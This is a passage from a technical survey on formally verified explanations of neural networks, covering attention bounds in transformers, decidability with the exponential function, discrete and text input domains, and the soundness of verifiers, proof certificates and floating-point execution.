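This straight line lies just above the curved class boundary. The explanation covers 70.9% of the domain, and class 1 itself covers 71.7%. Here the loose bound reduces the space explanation's coverage by less than one percentage point, but it means the abductive explanation must include an extra feature. With many units, both kinds of explanation can lose much more.

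### Attention multiplies two unknowns

A transformer represents each word of a sentence, or each patch of an image, as a vector. Attention uses weighted sums to compute three new vectors for every position, called the query, the key and the value. The score between positions i and j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by a constant. Softmax turns the scores for position i into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output at i is the weighted average of all the value vectors.

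In a ReLU network, every multiplication has a known number on one side. In attention, the query and the key both depend on the input, so their product multiplies two unknowns. The softmax weights are exponentials divided by a sum of exponentials, and they multiply values that also depend on the input. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, presented the first verifier for Transformers. They proved that a prediction stays the same when the vectors of chosen words move by up to a distance ε. They also note that each output depends on all positions at once, and that tracking those dependencies backwards through the network takes a lot of time and memory, so their method computes the bounds for attention in a forward pass.

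Products are bounded by planes instead of straight lines. Suppose a query entry q and a key entry k both lie between 0 and 2. The method of Shi and colleagues then bounds q·k from above by 2·q and from below by 0. At q = 2 and k = 0, the product is 0 but the upper plane allows 4. The plane 2·k is exact at that point but allows 4 at q = 0 and k = 2, where the product is also 0. The smaller of the two upper bounds is much tighter and never exceeds the true product by more than 1.

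However, the smaller of two planes A and B is not a plane, so a verifier that passes one upper and one lower plane from layer to layer can't use it directly. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) rewrites it as A − ReLU(A − B), so that existing methods for bounding ReLUs apply. One version of the paper's tool picks a plane by a simple rule, and the other searches numerically for the best combination. An SMT solver wouldn't need this rewriting, since its formula can include both inequalities, but it would need two extra constraints for each of a very large number of products.

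Softmax adds its own error if the verifier bounds each attention weight separately. For two positions with scores between 0 and 1, the first weight is σ(s1 − s2), so both weights lie between 0.269 and 0.731. If both values are 10, their weighted average is always 10, but treating the weights as independent allows anything from 5.4 to 14.6. Adding the linear constraint that the weights sum to 1 restores the exact answer. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) lists this constraint among the techniques that an earlier verifier used to gain speed and precision.

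*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derives tighter linear bounds on softmax. On attention networks for MNIST, these certified clearly more of 500 test images than the older bounds did. They also improved the results for a transformer that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. The paper leaves tight bounds for the products in attention to future work.

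### Why depth makes the bounds looser

The bounds computed for one layer set the ranges for the next, so errors accumulate. Products make this worse. Even with both planes on each side, the gap between the upper and lower bounds at the centre is half the product of the two ranges' widths. If q and k each vary over a width of 0.2, the gap is 0.02. If looser bounds in the previous layer double both widths, the gap rises to 0.08. The verifier then passes these wider ranges through softmax and another set of products before the next layer begins. As a result, explanations keep more words fixed than necessary.

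Layer normalisation limits how wide the ranges can grow. It subtracts the mean from a vector's d entries and divides them by their standard deviation. The results add up to 0 and their squares add up to d, so no entry can be larger than √(d − 1) in absolute value. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses this fact to limit the width of the ranges after each layer, whatever the depth and the size of ε. But in the smallest version of the language model GPT-2, d is 768, so the limit is 27.7 in each direction before the layer's learned rescaling, while a typical normalised entry has a size of about 1. A range that has reached the limit therefore gives almost no information about the entry.

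The same paper reduces the error elsewhere by keeping the attention products as polynomials instead of enclosing them between planes. This is exact if no layer normalisation comes directly before the products, as in BERT-tiny, a very small BERT language model. GPT-2 applies layer normalisation there, which requires an extra error term. Softmax, GELU and the output of layer normalisation remain approximate in both models.

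### Solvers that keep the exponential function

A solver could also handle e^x directly instead of using the lines, but it isn't known whether any algorithm can answer every such query. Alfred Tarski proved that real arithmetic with addition and multiplication is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether each statement in it is true. He asked whether this still holds when e^x is added.

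Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, connected this question to neural networks. Their theorem covers networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic activation, ln(ReLU(x) + 1). Verifying such networks is decidable exactly if the answer to Tarski's question is yes. One half of the equivalence is straightforward, since e^x and arithmetic can define all four activations. The other half requires network queries to express everything in Tarski's language, including multiplication. The logarithm makes that possible. For non-negative u, v and w, the condition

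```
ln(u + 1) + ln(v + 1) = ln(w + 1)
```

is linear in the outputs of three logarithmic units, yet it holds exactly when (u + 1)·(v + 1) = w + 1. The equivalence applies to networks that can use the whole set of activations, so it leaves open whether sigmoid networks alone are easier.

Exact ties show part of the difficulty. A program can compute the difference between two outputs to more and more digits, and if the difference isn't zero, its sign eventually becomes clear. But if the difference is zero, no number of digits can prove that, so the program needs some other argument to stop. Schanuel's conjecture would supply one, because it rules out unexpected algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials. Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that the conjecture's version for real numbers implies a positive answer to Tarski's question.

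Whether the real exponential field is decidable was still an open question in late 2026. In June, *On the Elementary Theory of the Real Exponential Field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) gave a new proof of Macintyre and Wilkie's result that again assumes Schanuel's conjecture. It also notes that decidability is equivalent to a weak form of the conjecture. In September, *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) described decidability as a conjecture. In November, *Revisiting the Conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (D'Aquino and Eterović, 2026) still had to assume Schanuel's conjecture.

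Practical solvers avoid the problem by allowing a small tolerance δ. The best known, dReal, answers either that the query is unsatisfiable or that it becomes satisfiable once every constraint is loosened by δ. When both are true, it may give either answer. This removes the need to recognise exact ties, and on a bounded domain the solver always finishes. The first answer is a proof about the real functions, so an explanation based on it is sufficient. The second may be another spurious counterexample.

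In the classifier with one sigmoid, fixing x2 = 0.6 leaves a slack of about 0.007 at the worst value of x1. With δ = 0.001, the solver must report that the query is unsatisfiable. With δ = 0.01, it may report the loosened query as satisfiable, in which case x1 would stay fixed.

The problem is still computationally hard when an error tolerance is allowed. Isac and colleagues show how to turn any query with a linear condition into a question about the largest value a network can reach. With a fixed error tolerance, that question is NP-complete, like the exact query for ReLU networks. Solvers such as dReal cut the domain into smaller and smaller boxes, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

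### How large the verified transformers are

Liu and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the verification of transformers "still remains at a very early stage". They tested ten models, each on 140 tasks about the sentiment of a text. One model was TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT whose smaller published variant has 14.5 million parameters. For most tasks, their method proved robustness more precisely than the method of Shi and colleagues, but took more time.

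These robustness proofs can also be used for explanations. Each task lets the vectors of chosen words move by up to ε and holds the other words fixed. If the proof succeeds, the fixed words suffice for the prediction within that neighbourhood. The deletion algorithm could therefore call such a verifier once per word and return a sufficient set of words. Shi and colleagues had already found that their certified bounds reflected how important each word was to the predicted sentiment. However, the guarantee covers small movements of a word's vector, and most points near a vector don't correspond to any word.

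*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* targets BERT-tiny and GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. Widely used language models are far larger. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, about 46,000 times as many as the smaller TinyBERT and 5,400 times as many as the smallest GPT-2.

Longer inputs widen the gap further. An attention head that compares every position with every other computes n² scores for n positions, and each score is a sum of products. With vectors of 64 entries, one head in one layer has 25,600 products to enclose between planes for a sentence of 20 words, and 640 billion for a document of 100,000 words. The verified transformers also produce one label for a whole text, whereas a language model chooses each next word from many thousands, and each choice becomes part of the input for the next.

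## What does the guarantee mean when inputs are categories, counts, pixels or words?

Most points near a word's vector don't correspond to any word. Tabular data has a milder form of this problem. A yes-or-no answer enters a network as 0 or 1, but a solver that treats it as a real number also allows 0.5.

### Writing a finite domain exactly

Linear real arithmetic can restrict a variable to finitely many values with an "or". A yes-or-no feature b gets the constraint "b = 0 or b = 1", and a count from 0 to 4 gets five alternatives. Unordered categories often enter a network in one-hot form, with one indicator per category. For blood groups, the domain is

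```
gA = 0  or  gA = 1
gB = 0  or  gB = 1
gAB = 0  or  gAB = 1
gO = 0  or  gO = 1
gA + gB + gAB + gO = 1
```

The last line makes exactly one indicator equal to 1. Without it, the domain would include people with two blood groups and people with none.

Every "or" adds a split for the solver, on top of those for the ReLUs. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations of values. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) reports that each such "or" drastically increases the computation needed for verification, so most people write 0 ≤ b ≤ 1 instead of "b = 0 or b = 1". The domain then includes values such as 0.97, which are meaningless for a yes-or-no feature.

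One-hot features also change what an explanation can express. Someone with blood group A has the indicators (1, 0, 0, 0). If the deletion algorithm frees only gA, nothing changes, because the three zeros still force gA to be 1. If it can also free gB, the explanation keeps gAB = 0 and gO = 0, which means "the blood group is neither AB nor O" and is more general than fixing the group to A. Kolárik and colleagues describe a related type, the inflated explanation, which gives each chosen feature a set of permitted values. To test whether blood group matters at all, the algorithm has to free all four indicators together.

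### What carries over from a larger domain

Suppose a solver has proved an explanation over intervals, but the inputs that can actually occur form a smaller set. The proof still applies to them, by a simple transfer rule:

> If φ is an explanation of class c over a domain D, and S is a subset of D, then φ is an explanation of class c over S.

This holds because any input in S that satisfies φ also belongs to D, so the network assigns it class c. In the solver, restricting D to S adds constraints, and adding constraints to a contradictory set cannot make it satisfiable. The explanation is empty over S if no input in S satisfies φ, which cannot happen when φ covers a sample point from S.

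A counterexample found in S is also in D, but one found in D may lie outside S. Minimality and contrastive explanations both depend on counterexamples, so neither carries over from D to S.

A network with one yes-or-no feature b shows the difference. It computes

```
g(b) = ReLU(b) − 2·ReLU(b − 0.5)
```

and predicts class 2 if g(b) exceeds 0.25 and class 1 otherwise. At b = 0 and b = 1, g is 0, so both possible inputs get class 1 and b is irrelevant. Between them, g rises to 0.5 at b = 0.5. A solver that works over the interval returns b = 0.5 as a counterexample, and the deletion algorithm keeps b in the explanation. The solver would also report {b} as a contrastive explanation, although neither possible value changes the class.

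Widening b into a range doesn't help, because a search starting from b = 0 ends at 0 ≤ b ≤ 0.25, which looks more general but covers no additional inputs.

A program can fix this without encoding every domain exactly from the start. It checks each counterexample, and if b has a fractional value, it adds "b = 0 or b = 1" for that feature and runs the query again. A network whose margin between the classes is linear in b doesn't need this fix, because the margin's lowest value over the interval is always at 0 or 1, so the interval gives the same answer as the exact domain.

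Counts show a different effect. The earlier example network predicts class 1 when 6·x1 − 4·x2 + 5·x3 ≥ 0. Suppose its three features are counts from 0 to 4. The worst values, 0 and 4, are themselves counts, so the minimal abductive explanations at (1, 1, 3) stay the same. The interval explanations do not. With x2 free, the remaining margin is 5, and over the reals, widening x1 first spends all of it. Over the counts, the next value below 1 is 0, which would cost 6, so x1 stays at 1 or more and the margin of 5 lets x3 fall from 3 to 2:

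| Domain, with x1 widened first | Explanation | Inputs covered, out of 125 |
|---|---|---|
| Real intervals | x1 ≥ 1/6 and x3 ≥ 3 | 40 |
| Counts | x1 ≥ 1 and x3 ≥ 2 | 60 |

The search over real numbers used up the margin by widening x1 to include fractional values that no input can have. When the search uses only counts, widening x3 first gives the same explanation as widening x1 first, so in this case using the exact domain also means that the explanation no longer depends on the order.

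### Chest pain on a continuous axis

The heart-attack model described earlier has several features of this kind. Labbaf and colleagues define explanations for both discrete and continuous domains, but Kolárik and colleagues state that their survey omits discrete domains and encodes every domain as an interval. The survey's plots show chest pain on a continuous axis from 0 to 3, and the number of major blood vessels on one from 0 to 4.

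The number of vessels is a count, so it must be a whole number. The chest-pain number is a label that, in the UCI Heart Disease data on which the model is based, stands for typical angina, atypical angina, pain other than angina, or no symptoms. Sex and the results of the resting electrocardiogram and the thallium scan are also labels.

By the transfer rule, explanations proved over the intervals are still correct for every real patient. What they mean is less clear. Suppose an explanation of "high risk" contained the invented condition 2·pain + vessels ≥ 5. For actual patients, it is equivalent to this table:

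| Chest-pain code | Number of vessels that satisfies the condition |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 1 | 3 or 4 |
| 2 | 1 to 4 |
| 3 | any |

The chest pain code doesn't measure severity, so the condition can't be read as "the worse the chest pain, the fewer vessels it takes". The three kinds of pain can arguably be ordered by how closely they resemble angina, but "no symptoms" has no obvious place in that order, and there is no reason to treat the steps between codes as equal. If someone renumbered the categories and retrained the network, the new network might have a different slope or no linear relation at all.

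The inequality can still describe the network accurately, because the network multiplies the code by its weights. Kolárik and colleagues also write that the relation between chest pain and vessels resembles real-world phenomena. That is a medical claim, which would need evidence that the order and spacing of the codes correspond to something in patients.

Treating codes as continuous also affects the measures of generality. In the heart-attack study, a sex code that can move from 0 to 0.25 counts as relaxed, although the explanation still covers only one sex.

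Comparisons by inclusion have a similar weakness. For chest pain and vessels, Labbaf and colleagues found that the fully reduced explanation focused on those two features strictly contained the slice of the general one in 89% of cases. But patients can occupy only 4 × 5 = 20 points in the plane of these two features. Two regions with different borders can contain the same subset of those points, so some of these strict inclusions may make no difference to any patient.

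Using exact domains might be computationally feasible for this model, because the two features have only 20 combinations of values, while the 50 hidden units have up to 2^50 combinations of states.

### Pixels between two grey levels

A pixel in an MNIST image is a whole number from 0 to 255. An exact domain would need 784 constraints, one per pixel, with 256 alternatives each, and would contain about 10^1,888 images. Tools instead treat pixels as real numbers, usually after dividing by 255, which puts neighbouring grey levels about 0.004 apart.

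For explanations that let a pixel change by at most ε, this spacing determines how many images the proof covers. With ε = 0.1, a freed pixel can take up to 51 levels. With ε = 2/255, the value in FAME's CIFAR-10 experiments, it can take at most five. If ε is below 1/255, it can only keep its original level, so the proof covers only the sample.

A program can test a counterexample with fractional grey levels by rounding every pixel to the nearest permitted level and running the network on the result. If the class still differs from the sample's, the rounded image is a genuine counterexample. Otherwise the test is inconclusive, because another image in the region with permitted levels might be a counterexample.

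Rounding moves each pixel by at most 1/510, but the changes can add up. If all of a unit's weights have size 1, rounding 784 pixels can change its incoming sum by up to about 1.5. Finer grey levels reduce this effect. The interval is usually a reasonable substitute for the exact domain of pixels, but words have no similar grid of closely spaced values.

### The embedding gap

A network needs numerical input, so a function called an embedding first turns each word or whole sentence into a vector. The solver then checks a region of the vector space. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "embedding gap" for the fact that some vectors correspond to no sentence. It also uses the term more broadly for any mismatch that the embedding introduces, such as placing sentences with different meanings close together.

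Cordeiro and colleagues use the term for any network whose inputs stand for something other than vectors of real numbers, including yes-or-no questions coded as 0 or 1. We know exactly which vectors represent actual answers to a yes-or-no question, but we usually don't know which represent actual text, because we can't invert the embedding to list the sentences in a region.

A region of the vector space can therefore fail to match a set of sentences in three ways:

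- Most of its points may correspond to no sentence. The transfer rule makes this harmless for sufficiency, but an explanation may keep more words than necessary.
- Paraphrases of the original sentence may lie outside the region, where the proof says nothing about them.
- Sentences with a different meaning may lie inside it, and the proof then covers them too.

### Guaranteed explanations for text

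*On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) adapts abductive explanations to text. An explanation is a set of words in a review or tweet. A solver proves that if the vectors of those words stay fixed, the predicted sentiment stays the same however the vector of each other word moves within a region around its original position. Among the sets with this property, the method finds one that minimizes a cost function, by default the number of words.

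The movement of the other vectors has to be limited, because La Malfa and colleagues expect that most explanations would consist of the entire text if those vectors could move anywhere. Even when each vector can move by only 0.1, the smallest explanation for the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings" is the whole review.

Most experiments used a different region, the smallest box containing the vectors of a word's k nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. By the transfer rule, a proof over these boxes covers every text in which each free word is replaced by one of its neighbours. With k = 15 and 20 free words, one proof covers about 3 × 10^23 texts.

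All these texts have the same number of words in the same positions. A paraphrase that adds a word near the beginning shifts every later word and usually falls outside the guarantee. La Malfa and colleagues trained the vectors on the sentiment task itself, which draws together words associated with the same sentiment. The proof therefore covers replacements by neighbours that the embedding treats as similar in sentiment, even if they aren't synonyms.

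Linear arithmetic could also describe the k neighbours exactly, by requiring each free word's vector to equal one of k vectors. The box replaces these alternatives with one range per coordinate, which is much easier for a verifier to handle but also includes all the points between the word vectors.

La Malfa and colleagues used small networks with at most 20,000 parameters. Each word had a vector of five numbers, and the longest texts had 100 words. The networks were trained on film reviews and tweets, and La Malfa and colleagues chose 40 texts from each of three datasets to explain.

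La Malfa and colleagues searched for a smallest set using either branch-and-bound or the hitting-set method described earlier. The hitting-set method often failed to finish, so they added a search for adversarial examples that change only a few words. The explanation must include at least one of the words changed in each example, so examples that change fewer words narrow the choice more. For the two-word review "insanely hilarious!", this cut the time from 88 to 9 seconds. For another short review, the original method reached its two-hour limit without finishing, while the improved one took 79 seconds.

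Larger regions still took a long time. For networks with ten input words, the branch-and-bound method's reported time rose from about 8 seconds at ε = 0.01 to about 2,540 seconds at ε = 0.1, and it varied very widely between texts.

### Failures that may involve no real word

La Malfa and colleagues also tested Anchors, a widely used method that looks for words which keep the prediction the same in most altered versions of a text. Its explanations had an average estimated precision of at least 97%, but few of them passed the solver's test:

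| Network and dataset | Average precision of Anchors | Share proved sufficient over the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, film reviews | 99.6% | 12.5% |
| Fully connected, tweets | 97.5% | 7.5% |
| Convolutional, film reviews | 99.5% | 0% |
| Convolutional, tweets | 97.1% | 5.4% |

These results confirm that high precision on sampled texts does not prove that an explanation is sufficient, but they do not show that most of the explanations fail for real text. An explanation fails the test if any point in the boxes changes the class, even if that point corresponds to no word. The explanations that passed are also sufficient for all replacements by neighbours, and some that failed may be too. The percentages are therefore lower bounds on how many explanations remain sufficient under actual word replacements.

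The same problem affects the method's test for bias. La Malfa and colleagues call a decision biased if changing only protected words, such as a director's name, can change the class. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient explanation includes at least one protected word, because a sufficient set of words stays sufficient when more words are fixed.

One of their examples is the text "Whether or not you are enlightened by any of Derrida". With a movement of up to 0.05, every sufficient explanation includes "Derrida", so the decision counts as biased. But the vector that changes the class may not belong to a name, or to any word. Showing that the network treats another philosopher differently would require putting that philosopher's name in the sentence and running the network. With a box of k neighbours and one protected word, this takes only k runs.

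### Proving more regions or covering more sentences

Casadio and colleagues measured how well regions of a vector space match sentences. One task was to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, so that a chatbot can disclose what it is. The other was to recognise medical questions. A transformer turned each sentence into a vector, and a small network with 30 inputs classified it.

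They compared regions of different shapes and sizes on two measures. One is the share of regions in which the verifier proves that the class stays the same. The other is the share of altered sentences whose vectors fall inside the regions. A program produced these sentences by introducing misspellings, repeating or deleting words, changing tenses and, for the medical questions, rewriting whole sentences. For a network without special training, the results with the verifier ERAN were:

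| Regions | Robot questions: proved | Robot questions: sentences inside | Medical: proved | Medical: sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ±0.005 | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Cubes, ±0.05 | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Boxes around altered versions | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |

On the medical data, the smallest cubes contained only 10 of 11,209 altered sentences, so the proofs covered almost nothing except the original questions. The high share proved for the smallest cubes is therefore misleading on its own.

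The boxes in the last row fit the data better. Casadio and colleagues built each one by altering a sentence in several ways, computing the resulting vectors and enclosing them in a rotated box. For robot questions, the boxes had about the same average volume as the larger cubes but contained more sentences, and the verifier proved more of them. Marabou, a complete verifier, raised the share proved to 11.7% for robot questions and 61.6% for medical ones. Training the network against the worst points in such boxes raised the share further.

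The two percentages for a set of regions cannot be combined into one guarantee. The 47.7% counts sentences in all 3,400 boxes, including boxes without a proof from the verifier. The altered sentences also came from the same kinds of changes that Casadio and colleagues used to build the boxes, so a person's own rephrasing may fall outside the boxes more often.

Volume is a poor guide to coverage here. The boxes for robot questions take up about 6 × 10^−23 of the volume of the smallest box that encloses the training sentences, yet they contain nearly half of the altered sentences. In 30 dimensions, making a cube ten times wider multiplies its volume by 10^30. An explanation that covers a large share of the vector space could therefore miss most of the sentences people write.

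Sentences with the wrong meaning are harder to detect. One question in the robot data is "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" When Casadio and colleagues asked the language model Vicuna to rephrase it, one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The rephrasing drops the question of whether the listener is human. If its vector lies in a region where the verifier has proved that the network always predicts "robot question", the network will misclassify it. The proof is still correct in that case, but the region includes a sentence without the intended meaning.

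The proofs also don't cover the transformer that produces the vectors, only the small network that takes each vector of 30 numbers as input. An explanation of that network would be a condition on those numbers, such as a range for the seventh number, and a person could not translate it back into words. The explanations by La Malfa and colleagues are easier to read because each word has its own vector, so fixing a vector means keeping a particular word in a particular place.

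### From coordinates to objects

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) separates a proof about a network's numbers from a proof about the things those numbers represent. In its example, a network controls a car's braking using the distance to the car in front and the relative speed, both scaled to lie between −1 and 1. A verifier can prove that the network brakes for certain scaled values, but a further lemma must connect those values to metres and metres per second. Here, the lemma only involves undoing the scaling.

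The difficulty of proving that lemma depends on the kind of input. For the chest-pain code, listing the four categories is enough. For the robot questions, the proof would have to show that every question about the chatbot's identity has a vector inside the proved regions. No formula defines that set of questions, so Casadio and colleagues could only estimate coverage from examples. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that people should be able to write the embedding into the specification, and they name the language Vehicle as the only existing attempt to support this. People can use such a language to state the connection precisely, but they still have to prove it.

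For images too, a guarantee about pixel values needs a further argument before it supports a claim about shapes. Suppose an explanation of a handwritten 6 fixes the pixels around its closed loop. This does not prove that the network recognises the loop. If the whole digit moves one pixel to the right, the loop is still there, but many of the fixed pixels have different values, so the explanation no longer covers the image and the network may give it another class. To prove the claim about loops, someone would have to define which images contain one and show that the network classifies all of them as a 6, including those that people would read as a 0, 8 or 9.

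## Does a proof over the real numbers hold for the program that runs?

A proved explanation can fail on a running classifier for two reasons. The solver may report "unsatisfiable" when a counterexample exists. Or the solver's answer may be correct, but the formula describes exact real arithmetic while the program rounds its numbers. Checking the solver's work can rule out the first failure but not the second.

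### Exact fractions and fast approximations

SMT solvers typically compute with exact fractions. They store 1/3 as the whole numbers 1 and 3, so three thirds add up to exactly 1. This can be slow, because the whole numbers can become very long. Most neural network verifiers instead use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of binary digits. Processors handle these quickly, but most operations round their results. Isac and colleagues warn that a verifier repeatedly manipulates large systems of equations, and that rounding errors can make its answer wrong.

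A false counterexample can at worst leave a feature fixed unnecessarily, as with the spurious ones described earlier. But if a verifier wrongly reports that no counterexample exists, the deletion algorithm can free a feature that the prediction depends on. The explanation is then false, and the verifier returns no input on which to test its answer.

Programming errors can have the same effect, and they are hard to spot because nobody knows the right answer to most difficult queries. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, has to work around this. Under the rules described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample, which the organisers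 check by running the network.

This procedure can't catch a false proof if no tool finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for an entire benchmark of vision transformers, and no participant found a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with how Marabou used an external solver.

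Their benchmark consists of queries with known answers. For each query, they pick a random point within the allowed neighbourhood of an input and train the network to misclassify it by a small margin. At the same time, they train the network to resist the standard searches for counterexamples, then discard every case in which a stronger search still finds one. A verifier therefore can't settle the query with a quick search and has to attempt a proof, but any proof it reports must be wrong because the misclassified point is a counterexample.

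The benchmark contains 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. It exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT took first and second place at VNN-COMP 2025, so even the leading verifiers have contained bugs. A verifier that passes all the tests may still have bugs that the benchmark doesn't expose.

### Proofs that a small program can check

Mature verifiers are large and complex, and Komendantskaya considers it close to infeasible to prove one correct directly. The alternative is to have the verifier produce a proof for each answer and to check that proof with a much smaller program.

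Isac and colleagues added this to Marabou in 2022. Marabou saves the proof tree described earlier, with a Farkas certificate at each leaf, and the checker goes through each fork and leaf. It does this without any search or division.

Their certificates take a slightly different form from the one shown earlier, because every variable in a verifier has a lower and an upper bound. The multipliers combine the network's equations into a new equation, which need not lose all its variables. It only has to be impossible within the bounds. In one of their examples, the combined equation is

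```
−2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2 = 0      with  x1 ≥ 2,  x2 ≤ 1,  b2 ≥ 0
```

The left side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so it cannot equal 0. This form tolerates small errors in the multipliers. For example, rounding them might move the maximum from −2 to −1.99, which still proves the contradiction as long as the checker computes that maximum reliably.

A verifier tightens the bounds on its variables many thousands of times during a search, and saving a proof for each new bound would take too much memory. Marabou instead keeps one list of multipliers for each current bound. The multipliers define a weighted sum of equations that derives the bound directly from the original bounds. Some bounds follow from the definition of the ReLU. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, so is its input. A weighted sum of equations can't express that step, so Marabou stores it as a lemma with its own proof.

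Isac and colleagues tested Marabou's proof production on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, where Marabou reported 113 queries as unsatisfiable. Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, of which 77 failed the check. The SMT solver cvc5 then proved each of those 77 cases in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's answers were correct even though some of its proofs were wrong. This suggests using a fast verifier for most of the search and an exact solver for the few numerically delicate cases.

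The proofs did not cover Marabou's simplification of each query before the recorded search begins, so they do not rule out an error at that stage. Isac and colleagues also switched off some methods for tightening bounds because they could not yet produce proofs for them. The 5.7% overhead presumably excludes the slowdown from switching them off.

### Checking the checker

The original checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, as Cordeiro and colleagues note, so it can also make rounding errors. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Their version computes with exact numbers, and they proved in Imandra that whenever it accepts the certificate at a leaf, the constraints at that leaf have no solution.

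Separate proofs show that the two branches of a ReLU split cover all cases and that the eight rules for lemmas are correct. Desmartin and colleagues left the last step, a single proof that the whole checker accepts only true results, to future work.

Exact checking was slow. On 90 queries about a small robot's navigation network, Marabou took about 0.92 seconds to solve a query and write its proof. Checking that proof took about 0.05 seconds with the C++ checker and about 106 seconds with the exact Imandra checker, roughly 2,000 times as long. Both checkers accepted every proof. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to data structures they chose for ease of proof, so a faster version should be possible.

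*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) also shortens the proofs, first by deleting the lemmas that each certificate doesn't use. It then removes more lemmas by using up slack in the certificates. Suppose a combined equation has a maximum of −1, and any maximum below 0 is a contradiction. Replacing one lemma's tightened bound with the original bound raises the maximum by 0.5, and replacing another's raises it by 0.6. Either lemma can be removed, but removing both would raise the maximum to 0.1, and the contradiction would be lost.

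Across six benchmarks, the best method made proofs 37–82% smaller and cut checking time by 30–88%. It added 7–20% to the running time on most benchmarks. Smaller proofs also helped Marabou finish more queries. With 16 GB of memory, the original method ran out of memory on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu queries. When Marabou deleted unused lemmas during the search, it never ran out of memory, and the number of completed proofs rose from 82 to 107.

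Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proposes that solvers keep computing with floating-point numbers but export their certificates as fractions, so that a checker can verify them in exact arithmetic. The paper also proves that a contradictory system with d variables always has a certificate that uses at most d + 1 inequalities, however many the solver has generated. The earlier certificate for x1 + x3 ≥ 3.5, for example, uses four inequalities in three variables.

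### What a checkable explanation would contain

These methods would work well for explanations, because an explanation found by deletion needs only one such proof. The last successful query shows that the remaining features suffice, and it covers the earlier successes because they freed fewer features. For each remaining feature, the counterexample that made the tool keep it is enough to show minimality, without a proof tree. An interpolant also needs one proof, which the tool can get by running the query again with the finished formula as its first line.

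Isac and colleagues tested proof production on safety and robustness queries, not on explanations, but one of their benchmarks gives an idea of how long proofs for explanations might take. Each query in it tests whether small changes to an MNIST image can change the predicted digit to one particular other digit, for a network with seven layers of 250 ReLUs. Using the shortened proofs, Marabou finished 119 of the 189 queries within five hours each. For the queries that every version of the method solved, finding a proof took about 23 minutes on average and checking it took 6. An explanation has to rule out all nine other digits, so it would need nine proofs of this kind.

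Certificates of this kind exist only for methods that prove their results. NNV, another entrant at VNN-COMP 2025, also has a mode that scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Komendantskaya points out that certificates for such results would require formal libraries for probability theory.

### Why the running program can differ from the formula

Suppose the solver is exact and a certified checker has accepted its proof. The proof still describes sums without rounding. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216. It can't represent 2^24 + 1, which the computer rounds back to 2^24. The same three numbers can therefore give different sums:

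```
(2^24 + 1) − 2^24  =  0      32-bit
(2^24 − 2^24) + 1  =  1      32-bit, in another order
(2^24 + 1) − 2^24  =  1      64-bit
```

Each unit in a network adds up many terms, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs the program processes at once. Programs that split a sum across several processor cores may combine the parts in a different order on each run. The same weights can therefore give slightly different outputs for the same input on different machines, or on the same machine at different times.

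Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish soundness for the exact network from soundness for the network as it runs. Some verifiers account for rounding, usually by rounding the lower end of every range down and the upper end up. This guarantees that the range contains the exact result. It also contains the running program's result if the program adds in the same order as the verifier, but otherwise it may not. In the example above, a verifier that first subtracts 2^24 from itself gets exactly 1 without rounding, so it does not widen the range. A program that adds from left to right gets 0, which is outside that range.

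Szász and colleagues tested ten configurations of eight verifiers on networks designed to expose differences between the exact network and the program that runs. None was sound for every precision and every order of addition. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the verifier would still check the exact network instead of the program. The test networks are a worst case, in which the way the program runs can change the class of almost every input. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the outputs only slightly, so it can change the class only where the two highest scores are almost equal.

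### Counterexamples to a verified certifier

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched ordinary image classifiers for such inputs. The search targeted a program that certifies robustness, meaning that no input within distance ε of a given one gets a different class. The program computes an upper bound L on how fast the predicted class's lead in score over another class can change as the input moves. If the lead is greater than L·ε, the other class's score can't become the higher one within that distance. An earlier team had formally verified this program, which computes with exact fractions.

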